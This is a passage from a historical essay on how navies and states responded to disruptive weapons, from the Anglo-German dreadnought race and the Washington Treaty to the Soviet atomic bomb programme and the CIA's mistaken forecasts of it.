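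The canal's size also did not stop Germany from building dreadnoughts. In May 1906 the Reichstag voted money to enlarge the canal and build larger docks, in the same budget as the first two ships. Work on the canal lasted from 1907 to 1914, so the navy could have waited until about 1911 to start the ships and still had them ready when the canal was. Instead it started four in 1907 and had them all in service by the end of May 1910, about four years before the canal was big enough for them.

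Fisher also exaggerated when he said that German dreadnoughts "could not float" without dredging. The Nassaus drew only about 60 centimetres more water than the Deutschlands, and the bigger change was in their width. Some of the harbours may well have been too shallow, but the £12.5 million is Fisher's own figure, and he did not say how he arrived at it.

Fisher also argued that Germany's dredging would help Britain, because Germany would be paying to deepen coastal waters that had been too shallow for British battleships. He later said that thirty-three British pre-dreadnoughts could benefit. On this view, Germany's response to Dreadnought would restore some of the value that Dreadnought had taken from the older British fleet. The dredging could help only if Britain was prepared to send those ships into defended waters, and Fisher does not discuss mines or coastal guns.

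### What the Reichstag voted in 1906

Some accounts say the German naval law of 1906 provided for the country's first dreadnoughts, and others say it provided for only cruisers and torpedo boats. They conflict because two votes took place a week apart.

A naval law fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which Germany would replace each ship, while the annual budget provided the money. Tirpitz had wanted the 1906 law to add six battleships and six large cruisers. Each new design cost more than the last, and opposition in the Reichstag made him drop the battleships. The law, passed on 19 May, added 48 torpedo boats and six large cruisers, five for service overseas and one for the reserve. It left the number of battleships at 38, as set in 1900.

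A week later, the budget provided for two battleships of 18,000 tons, one large cruiser of 15,000 tons, and the canal and docks. The battleships replaced old ones, so they did not need a new law. The navy called the first two Ersatz Bayern and Ersatz Sachsen until it named them, "Ersatz" meaning "replacement". The large cruiser, Blücher, depended on the law, because without the extra cruisers Germany would not have been due to start another until 1910.

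A shortage of money is therefore a poor explanation for the gap in keel-laying. The Reichstag refused Tirpitz's six additional battleships but not the two he was due to start that year. Its vote came eight weeks into the budget year, so it delayed him by at most that long. Money mattered more before 1906, when the wish to avoid a quarrel over the canal kept the ships small.

The law also shows that Germany was expanding its plans while it was supposedly paralyzed. The usual explanation for the vote is that Germany had failed to separate Britain from France at the Algeciras conference on Morocco, and that Tirpitz used the resulting alarm to get his cruisers.

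### Where Germany went ahead regardless

The German navy built the cruiser Blücher even though it knew new British cruisers would outgun her, which is evidence against the claim that Dreadnought and the Invincible-class cruisers paralysed it. Blücher's designers had expected the next British cruisers to carry six or eight 9.2-inch guns, and they gave her twelve 21 cm (8.3-inch) guns. Before work on her began, the navy learned that the Invincibles would have eight 12-inch guns. It laid her keel anyway, because a new design would have come too late and cost much more than the Reichstag had approved. When she entered service in October 1909, the Invincibles had already made her obsolescent.

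Germany reacted differently to two advances from the same British budget. It began redesigning its battleships early in 1905, well before the Reichstag voted the money, but it discovered its mistake about the cruiser after the vote and built the ship to the existing design.

Engines might also have caused a long delay. Dreadnought had steam turbines, on which the British firm Parsons held a monopoly. Parsons wanted a royalty of a million marks, about £49,000, for each one. The German Construction Department advised against turbines for heavy ships in 1905, and German firms could not produce them on a large scale until 1910. Tirpitz chose not to wait, and the Nassaus were built with piston engines. These gave them a designed speed of 19 knots, compared with 21 for Dreadnought, although they managed just over 20 on trial.

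The lack of newer engines did not delay the German ships, but it made them worse, including in their armament. The older engines took up so much room in the hull that there was no space for the magazines needed to put all six turrets along the centreline. Four turrets had to go at the sides, and only two of those could fire to either side of the ship. A Nassau could therefore fire eight of its twelve heavy guns to one side, the same number as Dreadnought, which carried ten.

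Germany's lag behind Britain grew at each stage, which shows the effect of hardware on timing more clearly. Wilhelm approved an all-big-gun battleship within a few months of Fisher's committee settling on one. Germany laid its first dreadnought keel twenty months after Britain laid Dreadnought's, and Nassau entered service thirty-four months after Dreadnought. The basic idea reached Germany quickly or occurred to its designers independently, and most of the lag came from turning it into guns, turrets and a finished ship.

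### Whether to call it a pause

Germany went for a time without starting a new battleship, but "redesign gap" describes this better than "pause". Designers worked throughout, the budget included money for new ships, and the navy wanted to start building as soon as the new design was ready. There is no sign that Germany decided to stop building battleships.

The gap was partly a choice, since Germany could presumably have built the mixed-calibre design approved in January 1905. It abandoned that design before Britain had started Dreadnought, because the design could not match the Lord Nelsons and whatever followed them. The Lord Nelsons, Britain's last battleships of the old type, did more to interrupt the German programme than Dreadnought did.

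Dreadnought probably also contributed by making it harder for Tirpitz to keep building ships small enough for the canal, and it may have encouraged the move from eight heavy guns to twelve. These effects made German battleships larger and more expensive, but they did not paralyze German building, and Germany did not slow its funding of battleships.

### Seizing the German fleet in port

Fisher saw the years before the first German dreadnoughts were ready as an opportunity. In notes he printed with his letters, he says he urged the king to "Copenhagen" the German fleet at Kiel. He meant a surprise attack in peacetime, like the one he said Nelson had made on the Danish fleet in 1801. He thought Britain would take the German ships before they became too strong, probably without bloodshed.

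The evidence for this proposal comes mainly from Fisher, who wrote his fullest account of it years later, looking back on the First World War. He connects the proposal with a surviving letter of March 1908, in which he told the king that war with Germany was certain and that Britain should have Russia and Turkey on its side. That letter does not mention seizing a fleet, and the extract from his 1907 letter does not contain the plan either. He may have raised it only in conversation.

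The idea was also older than the dreadnought gap. Fisher supposedly suggested a "picnic at Kiel" to the king over dinner in the autumn of 1904, before his committee had designed anything. Under the plan, two British ships would go alongside each German one and lead it away. At the time, Fisher worried that Germany was trying to start a war between Britain and Russia. In 1919 he was still recommending the method, this time for Britain and the United States to use against any other country that enlarged its navy.

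Fisher's later case for an attack in 1907 relied on a false figure. He wrote in the notes that in May of that year Britain had seven dreadnoughts "ready for battle" and Germany had none. In his 1907 letter, he described the same seven as "built and building", and only Dreadnought herself was in service. The first chance to use a substantial force of the new ships before Germany had any would have come shortly before October 1909, when Nassau was due to join the fleet. Britain was much stronger than Germany in 1907 because of its older battleships and smaller craft. An Admiralty document that Fisher quoted in the letter listed 123 destroyers and 40 submarines for Britain that August, and 48 destroyers and one submarine for Germany.

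Germans had reason to fear such an attack whether or not it was official policy. Tirpitz's strategy was to build a fleet that could damage the Royal Navy so badly that Britain would not risk a battle. Until the fleet was that strong, it could alarm Britain but not deter it. Tirpitz (1932), in *Mémoires du Grand-Amiral von Tirpitz*, called this period the "danger zone". A gap in construction would have kept Germany in it longer, although a sudden increase in battleships could have provoked the attack that Tirpitz wanted to avoid.

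Fisher also says that Wilhelm complained in a letter to Lord Tweedmouth, then the navy's political head, that Fisher was the most dreaded man in Germany. Fisher enjoyed that reputation and may have embellished the story. He says that even a hint of his plan caused so much anger that nothing came of it, and that the Admiralty instead kept moving its main strength into northern waters. It did so quietly until the American naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan pointed out in a magazine that 88 per cent of Britain's guns were now aimed at Germany.

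## Building resumes: Germany, Britain and the other navies, 1907–1922

Germany laid down four dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907 and five more *capital ships* in 1908. Capital ships were a navy's largest fighting ships, in these years dreadnought battleships and dreadnought cruisers. Britain was meanwhile cutting its programme, and by the end of 1908 it had begun only one more capital ship than Germany.

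| Year | Begun by Britain | Begun by Germany | British running total | German running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1906 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1907 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1908 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 1909 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 12 |
| 1910 | 6 | 4 | 22 | 16 |
| 1911 | 5 | 4 | 27 | 20 |
| 1912 | 7 | 3 | 34 | 23 |
| 1913 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 26 |
| 1914 | 2 | 1 | 42 | 27 |

The British figures include three ships that Australia, New Zealand and Malaya paid for, but not ships that British yards built for foreign navies. The German figures leave out the armoured cruiser Blücher.

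Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, lists the keel dates behind most of these counts, but two look wrong. He has Britain starting Collingwood in February 1907, which would mean she took 38 months to build, while her two sister ships took 23 and 28. He has Germany starting Kaiser in October 1910 and finishing her in 22 months, far faster than German yards worked. Other lists give February 1908 for Collingwood and 1909 for Kaiser. The Collingwood date matters because Sondhaus uses it to argue that Britain had once started a ship before Parliament voted the money, as Britain later accused Germany of doing.

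### Britain slows down, 1906–08

In late 1905, the outgoing Conservative government recommended in the Cawdor Memorandum that Britain lay down four capital ships a year. The Liberals who replaced it won a landslide in January 1906, and many of them had campaigned for less spending on arms and more on social programmes. The Liberal government ordered three ships in 1906–07, three in 1907–08 and two in 1908–09. The navy's budget fell from £38.5 million in the Conservatives' last year to £34.3 million in 1907–08.

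Britain had the designs, yards and money to build more ships, so slowing down was a choice. The Admiralty did not resist it very hard. Fisher thought he could not justify more than two ships for 1908–09, because Germany was late with its first dreadnoughts and Britain would have ten of the new capital ships finished by 1910 to Germany's five. That forecast was exactly right, but it counted only finished ships, and Britain's lead in ships begun had almost disappeared.

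### The German law of 1908

Germany had been starting about three large ships a year, two battleships and a large cruiser. In November 1907 it published a new naval law that raised this to four a year for 1908–11, then lowered it to two a year for 1912–17. The law cut the age at which Germany would replace a battleship from 25 years to 20. It also turned the twenty large cruisers in the fleet plan into dreadnought cruisers, which raised the planned number of capital ships from 38 to 58. The naval budget rose from £13.9 million to £17 million, after growing by about £1 million a year for a decade.

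The 1908 law sped up German battleship construction. The plan that Pretyman had described to the Commons in 1905 is a better baseline than the old rate, since it predates Dreadnought. Under that plan, Germany would have started about six battleships in 1908–11. The law provided for twelve, and Germany built them all. On paper, the law mostly brought construction forward, with sixteen ships in four years and twelve in the next six. That averages 2.8 a year, slightly less than the old rate. But Tirpitz wrote in his memoirs that he never intended to let the rate fall to two, and he planned another law to fill the gap.

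Critics then and since have asked whether British restraint encouraged the German law. The deepest cut, the two-ship programme, can't have done so, because the Admiralty proposed it in December 1907, a few weeks after Germany published the law. The earlier cuts could have, and Sondhaus thinks British complacency gave Tirpitz his opening. If Britain had already been building four or five ships a year, the law might have been harder to sell to the Reichstag.

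But Tirpitz's ambitions predated the British cuts. His 1906 law, which he began preparing before the Liberals took office, had already added six large cruisers to the planned fleet. He also wanted what he called an Iron Budget, under which the law would require ships to be replaced automatically and no Reichstag could refuse the money. A shorter replacement age brought that closer. It also helped protect Germany against any advance that made existing ships obsolete. When the German ambassador in London suggested in June 1909 that Germany appease Britain by returning to a replacement age of 25 years, Tirpitz answered that technology was changing so fast that this would leave Germany with a dangerously obsolete fleet.

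British restraint therefore probably did little to cause the law, but it clearly didn't prevent it. It also made the law more threatening, because four German ships a year were more alarming when Britain planned two than if it had planned four. In August 1908 Wilhelm refused a British request to discuss limits.

### The ships ordered early

In the autumn of 1908, reports reached London that Germany had awarded contracts for battleships it was not supposed to order until the following April. If Germany had begun them early, it might finish them early. The Admiralty had expected Germany to have 13 new capital ships by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. It now thought 17 German ships likely and 21 possible.

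In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Seligmann went back to the intelligence files and found that the basic reports were accurate, although many historians have treated the scare that followed as an invention or a mistake. On 13 October a Berlin newspaper reported two early contracts, and Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché, confirmed the story. When German yards refused to let Heath in, the Admiralty turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 Dawson went to Danzig, where the Schichau yard also refused to let him in. He walked out onto the ice in front of the yard and saw that it had launched a small cruiser early and begun a large battleship on the same slip.

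At the end of March, Tirpitz admitted to the Reichstag that Germany had promised the contracts for the battleship Oldenburg and the cruiser Goeben the previous autumn. He said he had done it to get a better price, that the yards would receive no money until the Reichstag voted it, and that they had until April 1912 to deliver. Schichau had started early to avoid dismissing workers. The building times support his explanation. Oldenburg entered service 37 months after the official contract date, and Goeben about 39 months after.

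### Guns, mountings and armour

British officials had known for years that Germany had plenty of capacity to build hulls. In October 1906 Commander Philip Dumas, then the attaché, reported that German yards could build nine of the largest battleships and three large cruisers in two years and nine months. His report caused little alarm because a dreadnought's heavy guns, and the armoured turrets, or mountings, that carried them, took longer to make than its hull. A country could finish only as many ships as its gun factories could arm.

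The Admiralty therefore paid more attention to Krupp, the firm that made most of Germany's heavy naval guns. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its works at Essen between 1903 and 1908. Dumas visited in August 1907 and learned of two new workshops of 22,000 square metres each, intended only for German government orders. The best-known informant on Krupp was H. H. Mulliner, who managed a British gun factory and stood to profit from a bigger British navy. According to Seligmann, the Admiralty distrusted him for that reason and had better sources of its own.

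In July 1908 Captain Edmond Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought that once Krupp's new plant was working, Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each within three years. An Admiralty estimate two months earlier had put Britain's maximum at six a year. Further reports over the next year seemed to confirm Slade's view. Krupp ordered 1,020 tons of nickel, used in armour and guns, for the second half of 1909, about as much as the main British arms firms together used in a year. Visiting Argentine officers said they had seen about a hundred heavy guns almost finished at Essen.

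Slade's estimate was much too high. Germany had ten dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912 and reached 13 late in the year, as Tirpitz had told a Reichstag committee in March 1909. German yards were still taking 36 to 40 months to build a large ship. Seligmann attributes the error to two bottlenecks that hardly appear in the surviving British reports. The German naval office kept changing designs and holding up work while it inspected parts. A cartel of two firms, Krupp and Dillinger, also made nearly all the navy's armour plate and regularly delivered it late. The navy could do little about the delays because it had nowhere else to buy the plate.

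Germany could build ships only as fast as its scarcest part allowed, and between 1905 and 1909 that part may have changed from guns to armour without anyone in London noticing. The Admiralty had learned not to judge output by hulls, but then made a similar mistake by judging it by gun factories. Observers could count building slips from a boat and workshops from a train, but they could not tell from either how late the armour would be.

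Admiralty officials seem to have believed their own reports, despite a separate charge that they exaggerated what they knew to get more money. Lloyd George, the finance minister, called the reports "contractors' gossip". But Reginald McKenna, the navy's political head, had built his career on cutting military spending and risked it by demanding more ships. The admirals on the Admiralty board threatened to resign together. An internal handbook from January 1913, long after the Admiralty had anything to gain from the story, still listed both German ships as ordered in the autumn of 1908. After Tirpitz's admission, the officials were even less inclined to trust his assurances about delivery dates.

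### Eight ships

In December 1908 McKenna asked the cabinet for six capital ships, and the Admiralty soon raised this to eight. Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then in charge of trade policy, wanted no more than four. In February 1909 the cabinet agreed to build four ships at once and four more by April 1910 if Germany's actions made them necessary. Conservatives campaigned for all eight, and the House of Commons approved the second four in July, partly because of new dreadnought programmes in Italy and Austria-Hungary.

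Eight was also the most ships that British factories could supply with heavy guns in one year, according to Sondhaus, two more than the Admiralty had thought possible in 1908. The yards were short of work after three years of small programmes. McKenna estimated that one dreadnought kept about 7,000 men fully employed for two years.

The eight ships Britain ordered in 1909 brought it back to its earlier plan. The Cawdor Memorandum had recommended four ships a year, which would have come to sixteen from 1906 to 1909. The Liberals ordered three, three, two and eight, the same total. The 1909 order is usually described as an acceleration, but by the definitions used for Germany it was a resumption. The British acceleration began with the two ships that Australia and New Zealand offered to pay for and the programmes of five a year that followed.

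The eight ships also made little difference to the balance in 1912, the year people were worried about. Only three of them were in service by the end of that March, and without those three Britain would still have had twelve capital ships to Germany's nine. Germany's tenth, Oldenburg, followed in May. The eight British ships mattered more to the balance after that.

Britain could also pay for its programme more easily than Germany, although Tirpitz had expected that a Liberal government would be unable to afford the race. Lloyd George's 1909 budget raised taxes on high incomes, inheritance and land, which allowed the Liberals to build ships and keep their pension plans. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and the government had to fight an election before it passed in April 1910. In Germany, the Reichstag defeated Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow's tax reform in June 1909, and he resigned.

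He softened his bargaining position after Britain's decision. In January 1909 he had offered to build three ships a year for ten years if Britain built no more than four. That offer would have given Germany three more ships over the nine years to 1917 than its own law provided. By November he was suggesting that Britain build sixteen ships and Germany eleven over five years. The two sides were by then quite close on numbers, since Germany would accept a ratio of 3 to 2 and the Admiralty wanted 16 to 10.

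They failed to agree for other reasons. The new chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, wanted each country to promise neutrality if a third power attacked the other, which would have undermined Britain's understandings with France and Russia. Britain wanted a naval agreement without political conditions. It had also proposed in March 1909 that each country's naval attaché inspect the other's shipyards. Tirpitz refused because he wanted to hide the size and quality of his latest designs rather than the number of ships.

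### Britain makes its own dreadnoughts obsolete

In November 1909 Britain laid down Orion, the first dreadnought with 13.5-inch guns. Its shells weighed 1,250 pounds, compared with 850 for a 12-inch shell, and all ten of its guns could fire to either side. Orion outclassed all fourteen capital ships with 12-inch guns that Britain had begun in the previous four years. In October 1912 Britain laid down Queen Elizabeth, whose eight 15-inch guns fired 1,920-pound shells.

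Construction did not pause before either ship. Britain started Orion four months after it started Hercules, the last of its 12-inch battleships. The new guns were larger versions of a familiar weapon in similar turrets, and the new hulls did not require major canal work. The timing therefore depended less on the size of an advance than on whether existing factories and docks could produce the new ship.

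Germany took much longer to follow in gun size. It had moved from 11-inch to 12-inch guns with the ships it began in 1908, and it kept the 12-inch gun until it started Bayern and Baden, with 15-inch guns, in late 1913. The response lag, measured from Orion's keel-laying to theirs, was about four years.

Seligmann argues in a later essay that Tirpitz had planned for a race in numbers only, and that the Royal Navy beat him by competing on quality too. If Germany had sixty battleships, Britain would have needed about ninety to be sure of winning, and Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many. Because the navies also competed on quality, each new class raised the cost of staying in the race. This describes the effect well, but it is less certain that Britain intended to raise Germany's costs. The United States and Japan were moving to 14-inch guns at the time, and British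 designers had their own reasons to want bigger guns.

Improving its ships slowed Germany's building. Sondhaus says design improvements delayed four of the first thirteen German dreadnoughts by more than a year. According to more reliable dates, only Nassau and Westfalen were laid down more than a year after they were funded.

### Germany falls back, and the naval holiday

German starts fell from four in 1911 to three in 1912 and 1913, partly because the 1908 law had scheduled a drop to two ships a year. Tirpitz had meant to make up the difference with a much larger law, but his 1912 law raised the planned number of battleships only from 38 to 41. Russia was rebuilding its army, Germany's generals wanted more men, and Bethmann Hollweg preferred to spend on the army. Britain was also starting at least twice as many ships a year, which Germany could not hope to match.

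In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, visited Berlin in another attempt to reach an agreement. Germany again asked for a promise of neutrality, and Britain again refused. In March, Churchill, who had moved to the Admiralty and now wanted more ships, proposed a "naval holiday". Germany was expected to start three capital ships in 1913 and Britain five. If Germany started none that year, Britain would start none either. He repeated the proposal in 1913.

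The proposed building holiday would have left Germany very slightly better off in relative numbers and saved both countries a great deal of money, so it was not a trick to preserve British superiority. By the end of 1912 Britain had begun 34 capital ships and Germany 23, a ratio of 1.48 to 1. On Churchill's figures, another year of building would have raised the totals to 39 and 26, a ratio of 1.5 to 1.

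German leaders had other objections. A year without orders would have left skilled workers idle at yards and gun factories that depended on the navy. British yards, which also had merchant ships and foreign warships to build, could have restarted more quickly. A holiday would also have interrupted the legal timetable that Tirpitz had spent fifteen years protecting from the Reichstag. Neither country could ignore what others were building during the pause. Churchill later recalled that Wilhelm sent him a polite message saying that such arrangements were possible only between allies.

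According to Sondhaus, Tirpitz promised to limit Germany to five squadrons if Britain stopped at eight, but the offer was so vague that London did not reply. Some accounts wrongly say that Tirpitz and Churchill agreed on a ratio of 8 to 5 in February 1913.

### How long other navies took

The table shows how long after Dreadnought's keel was laid, on 2 October 1905, each navy laid the keel of its first battleship with heavy guns of a single calibre.

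| Navy | First ship | Keel laid | Lag in months | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Michigan | December 1906 | 14 | 1910 |
| Brazil | Minas Geraes | April 1907 | 18 | 1910 |
| Germany | Rheinland | June 1907 | 20 | 1910 |
| Japan | Settsu | January 1909 | 39 | 1912 |
| Italy | Dante Alighieri | June 1909 | 44 | 1913 |
| Russia | Gangut class | June 1909 | 44 | 1914–15 |
| Austria-Hungary | Viribus Unitis | July 1910 | 57 | 1912 |
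| France | Courbet | September 1910 | 59 | 1913 |

The American figure is low because Congress had authorised the ships before Dreadnought. Michigan had piston engines and a speed of only about 18 knots. The United States began Delaware, its first battleship to match Dreadnought's speed as well as her guns, in November 1907, 25 months after Britain began Dreadnought.

Brazil started its first dreadnought before Germany did, although no Brazilian yard could build one. It had ordered smaller battleships of the older type from British firms, then changed the order to dreadnoughts. The shipbuilding industry that gave Britain its head start also built for any foreign buyer who could pay. During the 1909 scare, British newspapers and politicians talked of buying the Brazilian ships, and Tirpitz's proposal that January would have limited the ships Britain bought as well as those it built.

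Money and politics held up the slower navies as much as technology did. Japan came out of its war with Russia in debt and with several captured Russian battleships to repair. Russia had lost most of its fleet, and its new parliament was reluctant to pay for another. Its first dreadnoughts took more than five years to finish. Austria-Hungary was mainly concerned with Italy, and measured against that rival it was among the quickest to respond. It laid down Viribus Unitis 13 months after Italy's Dante Alighieri, before its legislators had approved the money, and finished her slightly before the Italian ship.

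France is the clearest case of a navy that kept building the old type. Between July 1907 and July 1908 it laid down all six battleships of the Danton class, each with four 12-inch guns and twelve 9.4-inch guns. Dreadnought had already been in service for seven months when France started the first. The Dantons were about as large as Dreadnought and had the same kind of turbines, so France's choice of the old type had little to do with a lack of modern engines.

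French designers had considered a uniform battery, but the 9.4-inch gun fired faster than the 12-inch. French officers also drew a different lesson from Tsushima, where medium-calibre shells had wrecked the upper works of Russian ships. A ship with only heavy guns would have been bigger and more expensive, and France was short of large docks. Waiting for a new design would have delayed a programme that was already late.

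France's decision to build the mixed-calibre Dantons was more reasonable than it looks beside Dreadnought. France had settled its quarrels with Britain in 1904, and its likely enemies in the Mediterranean, Italy and Austria-Hungary, had no dreadnoughts in service until the end of 1912. Austria-Hungary was also building mixed-calibre battleships. All six Dantons were in service by the end of 1911, so for about a year neither rival had anything clearly better, though after that the Dantons were second-rate. In the end France also paused construction, beginning no more battleships for about two years after the last Danton.

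### The Washington Treaty

The First World War removed Germany from the race, and the United States, Britain and Japan soon began another. By 1921 the United States had six South Dakota-class battleships and six battle cruisers under construction, all with 16-inch guns, and Japan had a programme of similar ships. Britain had built almost nothing new since the war. In October 1921 it ordered four G3 battle cruisers of about 48,000 tons each, which would have outclassed every capital ship afloat.

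The following month, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships for ten years and scrap many of those they had. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty based on his plan. The treaty paused construction, with exceptions for ships that governments were unwilling to give up.

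| Country | Cancelled | Still allowed | Total capital ship tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Seven unfinished battleships and four battle cruisers | Two battleships nearing completion; two battle cruisers converted to aircraft carriers | 525,000 |
| Britain | The four G3 battle cruisers | Two new battleships, Nelson and Rodney | 525,000 |
| Japan | Four of six unfinished hulls, and eight planned ships | The new battleship Mutsu; two hulls converted to aircraft carriers | 315,000 |

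France and Italy each received a limit of 175,000 tons and could start replacement ships from 1927. New battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The countries with the most to lose from another Dreadnought had agreed to a cap that protected their existing fleets, because it ruled out ships like the G3s that would have devalued those fleets again.

The treaty did not save every older ship. Orion and her three sisters, which had made the first dreadnoughts second-rate, were barely ten years old when the treaty was signed. Britain sold two of them for scrap in 1922, sank one as a target in 1925 and sold the last in 1926.

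Several conditions helped Hughes succeed where Bethmann Hollweg and Churchill had failed. All three leading naval powers faced heavy costs and voters or legislators who were tired of paying. The United States could have outbuilt the others, so its offer to scrap more unfinished tonnage than anyone else was credible and valuable to them. The ratios roughly matched what each country already had or could expect to build. Battleships took years to complete in yards that foreign attachés could watch, so cheating was hard to hide. The powers also reached the kind of political settlement that Britain and Germany never did, through a separate treaty replacing the British alliance with Japan that had worried the Americans.

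Building then moved to the ships that the treaty limited less strictly. The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and within a few years all five countries were building cruisers close to those limits. It did not limit submarines. Aircraft carriers had tonnage limits, but these were generous for a new type, and the conversions gave the United States and Japan large carriers much sooner than otherwise. A further treaty in 1930 limited cruisers and submarines for the three largest navies and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

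The long pause also made it harder for Britain to resume building. Many British firms that made armour and gun mountings closed or turned to other work, and when Britain began rearming in the late 1930s, waiting for armour and mountings delayed its new battleships more than building the hulls did. The navy armed its last battleship, Vanguard, laid down in 1941, with four 15-inch turrets left over from two ships it had converted to carriers in the 1920s.

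## Atomic bombs, missiles and missile defence, 1945–1991

In July 1946, the United States tested two atomic bombs against a fleet of more than ninety empty ships at Bikini Atoll. An aircraft dropped the first, which sank five ships but no battleship or aircraft carrier. The second exploded underwater. It sank the old American dreadnought Arkansas and the Saratoga, one of two carriers that the United States had converted from battle cruisers under the Washington Treaty. It also left many of the ships still afloat too radioactive to use.

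The tests did not show how much the bomb had reduced the value of older weapons. For the Soviet Union, the important question was whether its army had lost value.

### What the bomb did to conventional forces

Stalin feared that the United States would use its atomic monopoly to dictate the post-war settlement, according to the historian David Holloway (*Stalin and the Bomb*, reviewed by Rudolf Peierls in The New York Review of Books, 1995). He did not expect a war soon, nor did he think that Soviet divisions had lost their value.

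American officers also thought the Soviet army remained dangerous. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a secret study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every atomic bomb in the current war plan would reach its target in one of 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people and would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into Western Europe and the Middle East, although fuel shortages would slow them later.

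The atomic bomb did much less to make existing armies obsolete than Dreadnought had done to make older battleships obsolete. It mostly added a capability, destroying a city with one aircraft. It also made long-range bombers more valuable, because air forces could modify existing aircraft to carry it. There were also very few bombs. The United States had about nine in mid-1946, used more than a fifth of them in the Bikini tests, and still had only about 50 in mid-1948.

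This helps explain why the United States did not attack while it alone had atomic bombs. Some Americans favoured a preventive war, and in August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly suggested starting one for the sake of peace. President Truman's administration disowned the idea. Such a war would probably have begun with the loss of Western Europe.

### The Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

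Long before Hiroshima, Soviet leaders knew that an atomic bomb might be possible. A British report on how to make one reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, and Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway estimates that the project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. That May, its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, and the secret-police chief, Lavrenti Beria, asked for only 400 more. According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Soviet leaders felt no urgency even when the first American test was imminent.

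Soviet leaders changed their minds about the bomb within two weeks of Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, Stalin signed a decree that made it the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the decree and four years and one month after the first American test. The United States had taken three years and nine months to get from President Roosevelt's go-ahead in October 1941 to its own first test.

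Lack of design knowledge caused very little of the Soviet delay. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, decided to copy it because they were under pressure to work quickly. Khariton's team still had to check every detail in case Fuchs was wrong, but they had a workable design more than four years before they had a bomb.

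The Soviet Union lacked plutonium. Making it required reactors, which needed uranium that the country did not have. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would find enough. American troops had just removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from what became the Soviet zone of Germany. A Soviet team found another 100 tons, which Kurchatov thought saved a year on the first experimental reactor. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the same zone, and most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe.

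The Soviet experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after its American equivalent. The first reactor big enough to make plutonium for a bomb started in June 1948, and the first bomb test followed fourteen months later. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947.

Problems at the plants explain some of the delay. Holloway says the Soviet Union had to shut the first reactor for a year, but that is hard to fit into those fourteen months, and other accounts say it was shut for about two months in early 1949. The uranium enrichment plants did worse, producing no highly enriched uranium until 1951. If they had produced it sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have used it in a simpler design.

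Espionage saved the Soviet programme time, commonly estimated at one or two years. Kurchatov learned from it which routes worked before he committed scarce material to them. He also learned, before his scientists had any plutonium to test, that plutonium undergoes spontaneous fission at a high rate, so a simple bomb design would fail. But the programme still needed uranium mines and reactors, and the time it took to build them determined when the first bomb was ready.

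### Why the test surprised the Americans

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces its forecasts back to October 1946, when analysts gave a range of 1950 to 1953. With further study, they leaned towards the later date. The July 1948 estimate, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The analysts repeated this forecast five days before the test. According to Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, they repeated it again three weeks after the test, three days before Truman announced it on 23 September.

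The analysts had correctly identified uranium as the bottleneck, but they relied on pre-war geological surveys to estimate how much the Soviet Union could get. They had better evidence from a chemical works at Bitterfeld in Soviet-occupied Germany. In January 1947, a source there reported that the works was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. The United States made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers later showed that some of the Bitterfeld calcium was going to a Soviet uranium plant. The monthly shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, but the analysts rejected the calcium figures because this exceeded the supply estimated from the surveys.

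Other good intelligence was also misleading. According to an estimate in the National Security Archive, there was definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, and a bomb made only with heavy-water reactors would be impossible before mid-1951. The plutonium for the first Soviet bomb came instead from a reactor that used graphite.

In 1908 the British Admiralty overestimated German shipbuilding because it did not see that armour supply was delaying the ships. The CIA later underestimated the Soviet Union because it saw a bottleneck but did not notice when the Soviets got around it.

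According to *JOE-1* (2009), Stalin wanted to keep the first Soviet atomic test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to build faster. He did not know that American aircraft could collect traces of a nuclear explosion. Soviet officials considered the bomb two years late, but it came almost four years earlier than Americans had expected.

### The decision to build a hydrogen bomb

The surprise gave new urgency to an older proposal to build a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which uses an atomic bomb to set off nuclear fusion in heavy hydrogen. Designers can make it more powerful by adding more of this cheap fuel. According to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, thought a single bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more. The commission asked a committee of scientists under J. Robert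 Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war, whether to make an all-out effort to build one.

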